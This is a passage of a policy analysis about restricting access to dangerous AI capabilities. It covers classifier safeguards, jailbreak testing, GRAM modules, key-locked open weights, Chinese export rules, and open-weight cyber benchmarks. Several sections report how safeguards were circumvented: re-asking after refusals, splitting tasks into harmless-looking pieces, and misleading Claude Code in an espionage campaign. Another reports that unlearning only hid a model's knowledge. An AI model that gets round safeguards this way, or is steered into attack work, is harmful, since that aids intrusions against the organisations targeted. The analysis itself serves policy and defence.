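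The drawback is the number of models the developer would need. Suppose a developer wants to control four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a company's private programming language. Each can be on or off, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 capability profiles. Offering every profile would take up to 16 full training runs, and a fifth subject would double that to 32. The developer would also have to keep all 16 models running, including some that few people use.

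Branching is a cheaper method, in which the developer trains one model on filtered data, copies it, and briefly trains each copy further on one restricted subject. The copies still need separate servers, unless the developer puts the extra training into an adapter, a small set of weights added to a shared model. The most common type of adapter is LoRA.

### Safeguard classifiers and fallback models

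Anthropic instead trained one model and put different checks around it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the cybersecurity check on Fable 5 has two stages. First, a probe, which is a detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. A separate language model trained as a classifier then checks anything the probe flags as suspicious. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block the conversation.

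Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of harmful exchanges, which it altered to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and on attacks generated by its automated testing tools. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works on its own, because they make large-scale abuse possible.

What happens after a block depends on the product. In Anthropic's apps, an Opus model answers instead, and the app displays a notice naming it. An API request fails and returns a reason, unless the customer has set up a fallback. An application could stop in the middle of a job if its developer didn't account for this.

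The rules have changed since the launch. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* now lists Opus 5 as the fallback for biology and chemistry, but still lists the older Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. There is no fallback for attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a block even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

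The choice of fallback model determines how much the public can do. In Anthropic's test of building working attacks on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4 percent of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 percent. In CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws from a description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1 percent. A user moved to Opus 4.8 therefore loses most of Mythos 5's ability to write exploits but little of its ability to reproduce known flaws. Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards and may refuse requests.

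The same weights can serve more than two groups. At launch, Anthropic planned a tier for biomedical researchers that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. Such a tier needs a different set of checks but no new training. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the newest pair, which again share one underlying model. Organisations can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through a life sciences program as well as the Cyber Verification Program.

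Anthropic also offers some of the restricted ability through a product, Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests patches for a person to review. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that Mythos 5.1 powers the product, which any business on the Claude Enterprise plan can use. The product does not give these customers direct access to the model.

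### How well the classifiers hold

The bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, but the way it was run weakens that evidence. The public contest tested Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, rather than Fable 5 itself. Participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each for a single task. A smaller private contest on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. Participants could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, and Anthropic acknowledges that these limits reduce its confidence in the results.

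Other testers got further. The UK's AI Security Institute got answers to single questions about offensive hacking within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack, but it couldn't reliably get the model to complete one. Trajectory Labs, a firm, got Opus 4.8, running with safeguards like Fable 5's, to exploit a Firefox flaw. The firm had developed its method against an earlier version of the safeguards and took five days to adapt it.

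Anthropic's automated attacker could restart when blocked and split a task into harmless-looking pieces. It completed 5 percent of a set of short tasks against Fable 5 and 57 percent against Opus 4.8 with its default safeguards. The classifiers make attacks slower and more expensive. But Anthropic expected them to withstand only several days of continuous attack by top experts, so the design depends on detecting new jailbreaks and repairing the safeguards quickly.

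Classifiers run on Anthropic's servers, so someone who stole the model's weights could run it without the classifiers. Anthropic wrote that a sophisticated, well-funded state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of gaining unprotected access to Mythos 5's biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights.

The restrictions also burden ordinary users. Silicon Canals reported that, soon after launch, Fable 5 was sending routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer to the weaker model. Anthropic still advises against using Fable models for professional biology research. It also charges for some blocked requests to discourage coordinated attacks, so a biologist may pay for a question that Fable didn't answer.

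Silicon Canals also found that another safeguard had been making answers about frontier AI development worse without notifying the user. Within days, Anthropic replaced it with a visible switch to an Opus model. A hidden downgrade is worse for the user than a block, because someone unaware of it doesn't know to seek help elsewhere or discount a bad answer.

### Permission checks triggered by dangerous content

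A classifier identifies what a request is about, while a permission check also depends on who is asking. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into prohibited, high-risk dual-use (useful to both attackers and defenders), low-risk dual-use and benign, and that the safeguards respond differently to each. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic blocks prohibited requests and also blocks high-risk dual-use requests from general users.

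Suppose two people ask for a working exploit for a published flaw, and the classifier labels both requests high-risk dual-use. The server then checks each account, sends the unapproved user's request to the fallback model, and lets the approved tester's request through. A request labeled prohibited should fail for both users.

Wybitul proposes checking identity only for sensitive topics, so an approved researcher would not have to switch models. But the system would still make every mistake the classifier makes, and it would fail if an approved user lent out their account or had it stolen.

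### Removing knowledge after training

A developer can also try to make a finished model forget a restricted subject, which is called unlearning. The developer trains the model further on that subject but rewards it for doing badly. In MaxEnt, a method Roland and colleagues tested, the training pushes the model to give every possible next token the same probability whenever the text concerns that subject.

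MaxEnt appeared to work until the researchers gave the model the short course of training, which reversed most of the forgetting. The model still had the knowledge but had behaved as though it didn't. Unlearning is therefore a poor choice when an attacker may get hold of the weights. It avoids repeating the original training, but a developer still needs a separate copy of the model for each profile.

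### GRAM: training a model with removable parts

In July 2026 Roland and colleagues proposed gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, to get the effect of many filtered models from a single training run. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains a block of artificial neurons called an MLP. GRAM adds several small blocks, called modules, alongside each MLP, one for each restricted subject. Training then works as follows:

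1. The developer labels each piece of training data as general or as belonging to one of the restricted subjects.
2. When the model reads a batch of virology papers, the shared part of the model and the virology modules both run. The training update always changes the virology modules. It changes the shared part only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment).
3. When the model reads general text, the update always changes the shared part. In a fifth of these batches, the modules for one randomly chosen subject also run and learn. This teaches the shared part to work well with or without them.
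4. Once the model is in use, the operator switches on the modules that a user's profile allows and leaves out the others.

With four restricted subjects, the output of one of these blocks for an input *h* is

E₁(*h*) + *m*₂E₂(*h*) + *m*₃E₃(*h*) + *m*₄E₄(*h*) + *m*₅E₅(*h*)

where E₁ is the main MLP and each other E is a module. Each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Removing virology means setting its *m* to 0 in every layer. The rest of the model keeps working, but it can no longer use what those modules learned.

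The second step is a compromise. If virology papers never changed the shared part, the separation would be cleaner, but the model would be worse at virology when the modules were on. If they always changed it, too much virology would end up in the shared part, where the operator can't remove it.

### What the GRAM experiments found

The researchers compared each model with an ordinary one trained on all the data. If a model predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did 60 percent of the way through its training, it scores 0.6 on virology. A perfect design would score at least 1 on permitted subjects and 0 on removed ones.

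The researchers began with two million computer-generated children's stories on 48 topics and treated four of the topics as restricted. When they kept stories about alien encounters, GRAM and data filtering both scored 0.99 on them. On stories about deadlines, which they had removed, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. These scores are well above 0 because a story about a deadline uses much of the same English as any other story.

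The next test used a model with 800 million parameters and more realistic data. The general data was web pages, scientific papers and code. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. GRAM's performance was close to that of filtering on the general data, the permitted subjects and the removed ones. It also resisted the short course about as well as filtering, and much better than MaxEnt.

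GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data. Filtering treated the unlabelled papers as general text, so the model learned the restricted subjects anyway and scored 0.85 on them. GRAM scored 0.60, probably because once the virology modules have specialised, they absorb most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers too, though the researchers have not confirmed this. This may be GRAM's most useful property, since no developer can label a frontier model's training data perfectly. But a model that scores 0.60 still keeps much more than 60 percent of the skill, because models learn more slowly as training goes on.

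The researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, to see how the method scales. As filtered models got larger, they fell further behind ordinary models on the removed subjects but stayed close on everything else. They also became harder to retrain. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general language, so removing a subject affects them little, while larger models learn more of what is particular to each subject. GRAM followed the same pattern at every size. The evidence is weakest for the largest models because the researchers trained each design only once at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. GRAM's score on the permitted subject at 5 billion was unexpectedly high, which they attribute to their training settings.

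The fivefold saving comes from counting training runs. The researchers compared five profiles: one with no restricted subjects and four with a single subject each. Filtering needs a separate run for each profile, while GRAM needs one run in total, which costs about as much as training an ordinary model. For all 16 profiles the saving would be sixteenfold if every combination works, and there is some evidence that it would. GRAM's virology score did not change when the researchers switched on all four sets of modules, even though the model had never trained with all four on at once. When they did the same with LoRA adapters, performance fell.

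The added modules slightly increase the computation needed to run the model. Each set is a tenth the size of the main MLPs, so access to one restricted subject adds about 10 percent to the computation in that part of the model, and access to all four adds about 40 percent.

### Open weights with a secret key

GRAM's tiers need an operator to control the modules. If a developer published the whole model, anyone could switch on every module. If it deleted the modules before publishing, approved users would lose them too. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a way to publish one file that works as two models.

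The secret key lists pairs of neurons, and pairs of larger units called attention heads, to swap between layers. These parts make up about 5 percent of the model's parameters. The published file runs as an ordinary model, but a user with the key can make the swaps first, which rearranges the same parameters into a model with extra abilities.

A developer can't add the key to a finished model, because swapping its parts would ruin it. The researchers therefore first train the model on public data in both its public and keyed arrangements. The movable parts learn only from the keyed arrangement, so the public model has to rely on the other 95 percent. They then freeze that 95 percent and train the movable parts on private data, with a penalty for any change in how the public model behaves.

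The tests used harmless substitutes for dangerous abilities because the models were too small to have dangerous ones. A model with 650 million parameters learned Spanish in its keyed form, while the public form showed no improvement. In a separate test of following instructions, the keyed form had a win rate above 85 percent on a standard benchmark, compared with about 15 percent for the public form. A smaller model memorised 400 invented facts about people. Its keyed form recalled all of them, while its public form recalled none.

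Training the keyed arrangement once every 20 steps added about 5 percent more computation. The public model also needed about 6 percent more training steps to match an ordinary model.

The researchers then tried to break the lock. Retraining the public model on half of the biographies revealed nothing about the other half. An attacker who knew 90 percent of the key still recovered almost nothing. They could partly identify the movable parts by looking for unusual weights, but could not work out how to swap them. The researchers do not prove mathematically that the lock is secure, and an attacker could try methods they did not test.

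The biography test also favors the lock. One invented person's salary can't be inferred from another's, so an attacker who has half of the facts still can't work out the rest. Practice at writing some exploits, however, helps with writing others, so an attacker might be able to teach the public model much of that skill from ordinary sources, without the key.

If the full key leaks, the lock stops working for every copy of that model. The key for the 650-million-parameter model is about 13 kilobytes, and El Feghali and colleagues calculate that one for a 100-billion-parameter model would be about 266 kilobytes, small enough to email. The developer could not recall the downloaded weights or change their key, and a new key would protect only a newly trained model. All users of a tier share the same key, so the developer couldn't tell from the leaked file who leaked it. An approved user could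 also make the swaps and publish the resulting model, which would work without a key.

Using several keys can limit the damage from a leak. The researchers built a model with three locked tiers, one each for German, Turkish and Spanish. A leaked key to the lowest tier would open only that tier, but users of the highest tier hold all three keys, so a leak from one of them could open all three. By comparison, a closed model's operator can cancel a stolen account within minutes. Key-locked weights therefore seem better suited to licensed or commercially valuable knowledge, where a leak would cost money, than to knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

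### How the designs compare

| Design | Extra cost | Robustness | Loss of useful ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models with filtered data | One training run and one deployment per profile | Strong if the labels are complete | Depends on how far removed and useful subjects overlap |
| Safeguard classifiers | Screening of all traffic | Experts need hours to days to find partial jailbreaks; no protection for stolen weights | Frequent false alarms in restricted subjects |
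| Permission checks | Screening, plus vetting of some users | Same as classifiers, plus the risk of shared or stolen accounts | Low for approved users |
| Unlearning | Short extra training; one copy per profile | Weak; brief retraining reverses most of it | Depends on overlap |
| GRAM | One training run; about 10 percent more MLP computation per subject | Close to filtering in small models | Small in tests; depends on overlap |
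| Key-locked open weights | About 5 percent more training computation | Resisted three attacks in small models; fails if the key leaks | Public model slightly slower to train |

The designs also differ in how quickly a developer can change them. Anthropic trained and deployed a new classifier within the 18 days of the June directive. With filtering or GRAM, the developer must choose the restricted subjects before training begins. If a government discovered a new danger in a finished model that had no module for it, the government would have to rely on classifiers or account restrictions until the developer built one.

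A developer could combine designs by training a model with GRAM, switching off the virology modules for most users, and still running classifiers on those users' requests. A jailbreak by one of them would then expose only the virology that the shared part of the model had learned. Theft of the weights would still be a problem if it included the virology modules.

### Can anyone separate hacking from programming?

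The overlap between subjects matters most in cybersecurity. A programmer has to understand how a program fails to fix a memory error in it, and an attacker needs the same understanding. Removing a model's ability to attack might therefore make it a worse programmer. Roland and colleagues accept that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible for any method to separate them cleanly.

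Their experiments don't show whether this would work for hacking. Their cybersecurity data consisted of research papers, and every profile kept the ordinary code in the general data. Switching off the cybersecurity modules made the model worse at predicting security papers, but the researchers did not measure whether it could still find or exploit a flaw. The Lisp experiment is more relevant because it removed one programming language and kept others. But a rare language is probably much easier to isolate than a skill that applies in every language.

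The simplest explanation of Anthropic's test results is that models get better at writing exploits as they get better at programming, which supports the objection. Mythos 5 was only slightly better than Opus 4.8 at reproducing known flaws but ten times as successful at exploiting Firefox. That gap might suggest that the skills are separate, but Mythos 5 is also the stronger model in general. Opus 5, a later model in the same line as Opus 4.8, exploited Firefox in 52.4 percent of attempts, according to Anthropic.

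Classifiers partly avoid the problem, because they restrict tasks without changing the model's underlying skill. Anthropic wants defenders to be able to scan their own code, so Fable 5.1 lets everyone look for flaws in source code. It blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form that machines run, because attackers are more likely than defenders to have only that form. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but anyone can read the source code of open-source software, so an attacker can use the permitted search to find flaws there. The classifier then has to stop the attacker from turning a flaw into an exploit.

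Filtering training data may not be much easier in biology. Anthropic tested its models on predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, though Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. This shows that a dangerous skill can appear without a matching set of training data that a developer could label and remove. It doesn't show that the skill would survive filtering, since the models had presumably read a lot of biology.

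A better test would be to train two large models on the same ordinary code, adding material about attacks for only one, and compare them on exploit writing and everyday programming. Roland and colleagues' models were far too small for this. By the usual estimates, their 5-billion-parameter model took about 3 × 10²¹ operations to train, roughly 30,000 times fewer than the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10²⁶. The researchers also don't know whether GRAM's separation survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The key-locked models had at most 650 million parameters. Of the designs that share one set of weights, only classifiers and the permission checks built on them have results from a frontier model in public use.

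## Can access be tiered once a model's weights are public?

Account-based tiers depend on a server that the developer controls, and a downloaded open-weight model doesn't use one. If the June directive had named such a model, a hospital in Lyon that already had a copy could have kept using it.

The only safeguard that remains once a model's weights are published is its training to refuse certain requests, which users can often undo easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute's testers didn't need to undo this training in DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. It occasionally refused a hacking task, but they got past this by asking again a few times.

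Many users want open weights because nobody else controls their access to the model. A company can keep its data in-house, adapt the model to its own work, and build on a version that no supplier can change or withdraw.

### What a government can still control

Access to a model is easiest to control before its weights are published. The Beijing company Moonshot AI put its model Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Until it published the weights, K3 was a closed model, and Moonshot could have turned away any customer. CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's testing centre, worked with the British institute to assess the model's hacking skills and published the results on 23 July. If the tests had shown something alarming, a government with authority over Moonshot could still have stopped the release. TechInformed reported that Moonshot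 later published the weights under a custom licence.

China already requires this kind of approval for AI services offered in China. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms before offering the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. By April 2025, 346 services had filed, according to Hogue-Spears's *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*. The rules don't cover weights that foreigners download, but Hogue-Spears argues that officials could extend the filing system to dangerous capabilities without much new law.

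Once the weights are public, the main obstacle to running a model is hardware. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each they take up 2.8 terabytes, and an Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 35 chips. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces that to 18. Few individuals own that many, but a company, a university or a criminal group could rent them. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips would not cover a customer that small, because its threshold is roughly 750 H100s. Chip controls can limit how many people a restricted company serves with K3, but they are much less likely to stop it from running K3 at all. Smaller open-weight models can run on a single chip or a good laptop.

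Most people will use a large open-weight model through a company that hosts it, because they lack the hardware to run it themselves. A host has accounts, billing addresses and request logs, so it can carry out the same checks as the developer of a closed model, and its government can order it to. But if an American host turns a user away, the user can look for a host in another country, or rent chips and run the model alone. A developer can also set conditions for hosts in its licence and sue a host that breaks them, but it can't switch the model off.

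### China's move from private talks to a public proposal

Reuters reported in July 2026 that China's Commerce Ministry had spent the past month discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai attended the talks, which covered open models as well as closed ones. Two sources said that any limits might apply only to future releases. Officials also discussed making the theft or leak of proprietary AI technology a national-security offence. Two of the sources said officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against Chinese interests.

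A group of Chinese legal experts had proposed a more explicit scheme in May, in a discussion summarised in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic open-source tools would file a simple notice, and developers of more advanced technology would have to pass a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or be available only in China.

The proposal that the government published on 16 October was milder. It lists 40 technologies to add to China's catalogue of export-controlled technology (商务部 [Commerce Ministry], 2026). Twenty-three concern AI, and the others concern solar power and biomedicine. The catalogue classes each technology as prohibited or restricted. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies may not export a prohibited technology under any circumstances. They can apply for permission to export a restricted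 one.

Among the technologies on the prohibited list are models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive grade of data in Chinese law, and high-performing AI agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. It also includes AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code. The restricted list includes models trained on "important data", a less sensitive grade, and AI-assisted methods of finding software flaws. It also covers the core technology of any large model that meets one of three tests, which EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) sets out:

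- The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it, the same figure as in the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten for performance, use or efficiency. The draft doesn't say whose rankings count.

According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a commentary in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang (荣, 2026), Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 are large enough to meet the size test. DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is not, although 荣 places it in the global top ten. The draft would have little effect on the published models among these four, because it exempts technology that is already public. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the exemption does not apply to it.

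### Which activities would need a licence?

For China's commerce ministry, the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Customers abroad can use even a restricted model through an API, a website or an app, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua on the ministry's answers to questions. Customers there can also run small versions on their own devices. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export.

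The ministry promises automatic licences for some lower-risk exports, including when a Chinese company installs a model on its own cloud abroad or publishes a model's weights. In these cases a company could export almost as soon as it reported its plans.

Under these rules, a Chinese developer that wanted to install an unpublished model with 3 trillion parameters on one German bank's servers would have to apply for an ordinary licence, which officials might refuse. If it published the weights for everyone, including the bank, it would get a licence automatically. A government concerned mainly with misuse would instead give the automatic licence to the private installation, since it could at least find out what the bank was doing. The rules make more sense as industrial policy, because they discourage companies from privately selling unpublished technology to foreigners and protect the open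 releases that have won Chinese developers many users abroad.

Beijing's concern was clearest in a sale of this kind. Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for about $2 billion. In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered Meta to undo the deal. 荣 describes the new catalogue as a way to state in advance which technology is off limits.

But a general-purpose model can write malicious code and look for software flaws, so officials could apply the misuse entries to models like K3 as well as to specialised tools. If they decided that a new model belonged on the prohibited list, the automatic licence for open releases would not help its developer.

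### Registration, and the proposal's status in December

The ministry started collecting information without waiting for comments. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control. They must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. The requirement also covers deals that were already under way but unfinished.

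On 22 October, 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. The outlet, a social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, published the news to rebut claims that China was shutting off AI exports. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, so the registration did not open a new market to the company. Two quick registrations suggest that the temporary system can work smoothly for prominent companies. They are weak evidence of how officials would treat a licence application, because registering only requires a company to supply information.

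Researchers at major Chinese laboratories also wanted to know whether the rules cover training or running a model on foreign-owned servers abroad, according to a Reuters report cited by EconoTimes. The answer affects any Chinese developer that rents computing power in Malaysia or the Gulf.

The comment period closed on 15 November. No public report of a final catalogue had appeared by early December 2026, so the licensing rules were apparently still a draft. The registration requirement stays in force until the revised catalogue takes effect.

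### Controlling use and controlling transfer

The table compares China's draft with the American directive of 12 June, taking a model on China's restricted list as the example.

| Situation | June directive (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) | China's October draft (restricted models) |
|---|---|---|
| A foreigner abroad uses the model through an API | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| A foreigner inside the supplier country uses it through an API | Licence needed | No licence needed |
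| The developer runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Licence needed | Automatic licence |
| The developer installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Licence needed | Licence needed |

Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that the Chinese approach reflects a preference for keeping research and intellectual property at home while selling access abroad. That approach is also much easier to enforce, because officials have to watch a few dozen developers when a transfer happens instead of finding out the nationality of millions of users.

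However, the draft barely limits what foreigners can do with a Chinese model. A foreign intelligence service could use a restricted model through an API, and a rival could send it enough questions to copy some of its abilities by distillation. The exemption also doesn't guarantee continued service, since officials had discussed broader limits on foreign access only three months earlier and could return to them.

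The ministry says it isn't targeting any country, and the draft has nothing like the three country groups in the Diffusion Rule. But members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, an international body that China has promoted, would get easier exports for joint work on skills, technology and rules.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The British institute found that open-weight models were only months behind closed ones in hacking ability, and that the gap was shrinking. In its 2025 tests, open-weight models matched closed models released 6 to 10 months earlier. For two models from 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the gap was 4 to 7 months. If the gap were years, governments could tier the closed models and ignore the rest.

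UK AISI ran two kinds of test. In the first, models got five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner exercises to problems for an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. In the second, models had to carry out a long attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a weaker Anthropic model that was seven months older. The institute treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

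The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus, though extra attempts don't help much if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

These results predate Kimi K3, which the joint British and American team tested later in July. The first of their two tests was ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a known flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. Scores include credit for intermediate steps, and the last step is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. K3 scored 32 percent overall, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, but it never reached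 the last step.

The second test, called The Last Ones, is the simulated attack that the British institute had used before. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model got ten attempts.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Strongest American closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities that led to arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
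| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks, out of 10 | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, so K3 was a clear advance for open-weight models. CAISI concludes from the one complete attack that K3 can break into small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if somebody gives it a way in. A real network would be harder to attack, because the simulation has no defenders, doesn't penalize the model for setting off alarms, and contains a route its designers deliberately included. K3's overall cyber rating is also less certain than other models' ratings, since it comes from ExploitBench alone.

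The testers switched off the closed models' system safeguards, so the table compares what the models can do, not what the public can get from them. If a member of the public asks Fable 5 for an exploit, its classifiers will normally send the request to a weaker model or return an error. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks in these tests. For someone without approved access to a model like Mythos 5, K3 might therefore be the more useful hacking tool despite its lower scores, though the joint assessment did not test this.

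The gap may have changed since July, because DeepSeek, MiniMax, Anthropic and OpenAI have all made new releases. It has never been constant. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, was only a modest improvement on an older DeepSeek model in cybersecurity, and K3 followed eight months later. If open-weight models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, one would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, between August and November. But UK AISI warns against such forecasts, because Mythos Preview was one of the largest jumps it had measured and open-weight developers may not be able to repeat it as quickly.

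### American policy and the case for restricting open weights

The US government has put almost no limits on open-weight models. The Diffusion Rule exempted them, and according to Axios, so does the unpublished August framework for reviewing new models. A developer may therefore face a 30-day review if it keeps its weights private, but not if it plans to publish them. This looks backwards on safety grounds, because a developer can still repair or withdraw a closed model after release.

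The administration hasn't publicly explained the exclusion, but there are practical reasons for it. Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models and are very unlikely to give them to the NSA before release. American testers can examine the models after they are published anyway. Once weights are public, an American order could bind only people and companies under US jurisdiction. The Straits Times reports that some American experts want the government to regulate the use of Chinese models. Even if a ban stopped a bank in Ohio from using K3, an attacker in another country could still use it.

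Woodward and Rogoyski compare open weights with encryption software. American law in the 1990s treated strong encryption as a weapon and limited its sale abroad. The methods spread anyway through academic papers and open-source programs, and the government had largely given up the controls by 2000. The comparison works well for a model that people have already downloaded, but less well before the weights are published. A good programmer could write encryption software from a published paper and run it on an ordinary computer, but only a few companies can train a frontier model, and a government can supervise those in its territory.

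The main argument for restricting the publication of weights is that nobody can reverse it. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability afterwards can only try to make the next model safer. Key-locked weights might eventually offer a compromise, but researchers have tested them only on small models.

Supporters of open release answer that secrecy also harms safety in some ways. 玉渊谭天 argues that testing a model costs much less than training one, so open weights let more researchers and governments look for problems themselves. Some safety research does require the weights. But a developer can also give selected testers private access, as Anthropic did with the British institute, so the argument is stronger for wider testing than for releasing the weights to everyone.

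A restriction also does little good if another open-weight model can already do the same things. Blocking a model slightly weaker than K3 would take a free tool away from honest users and barely hinder attackers. The case for restricting the first open-weight model to reach a new level, such as one that could match Mythos Preview at building exploits, is much stronger. If current trends continue, a Chinese company is likely to develop that model, so Beijing would have more say over its release than Washington. Analysts cited by Woodward and Rogoyski think China might become less willing to allow such releases if, for example, somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. If the October draft becomes law, officials could tighten its licensing system by ending automatic approval for open releases.

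## Does withholding a model make anyone safer?

The security case for withholding a model depends on three claims: attackers would do more damage with it, defenders can use the delay to repair their software, and the people the rule excludes are the dangerous ones. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

### What attackers did with ordinary accounts

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes this, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. The attackers chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each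 attack. After they misled it about the purpose, the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

The group got Claude accounts even though Anthropic did not offer Claude in China and tightened its rule on Chinese-owned companies that same month. Monitoring worked better than the country rule. Over ten days, Anthropic traced the operation, banned the accounts it identified and warned affected organisations, which it could not have done if the group had been running a downloaded model. The episode therefore supports keeping dangerous models closed and monitoring their use, rather than relying on country lists.

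The attack is also limited evidence for withholding models as strong as Mythos, because the attackers used a weaker Claude model that was already on sale. It sometimes invented login details or claimed to have found secrets that were public. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told a US congressional commission that the group had relied on familiar tools and techniques. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) describes the risk of AI greatly improving China's ability to break into networks as "more hypothetical than realized". Woodward and Rogoyski add that AI-run campaigns so far have exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. Attackers don't need Mythos to exploit weaknesses such as a hospital's unchanged default passwords.

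### Was the danger of Mythos exaggerated?

Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but said that what people knew about its use in the field did not justify the official response, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier rejected the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and complained that Anthropic asks the public to trust figures it won't explain. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, argued that the June controls addressed a hypothetical risk and ignored the real one, which is that much commercial software has exploitable flaws and no mandatory safety standards.

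The best independent review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), separates finding flaws from turning known flaws into working attacks, two skills often confused in this argument. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure the second skill. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had rated the two models equal, partly because testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview.

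The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws in May 2026 were 262 percent above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The security start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. When Mythos examined curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, only one of its five findings was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos found problems at a more advanced level than earlier tools.

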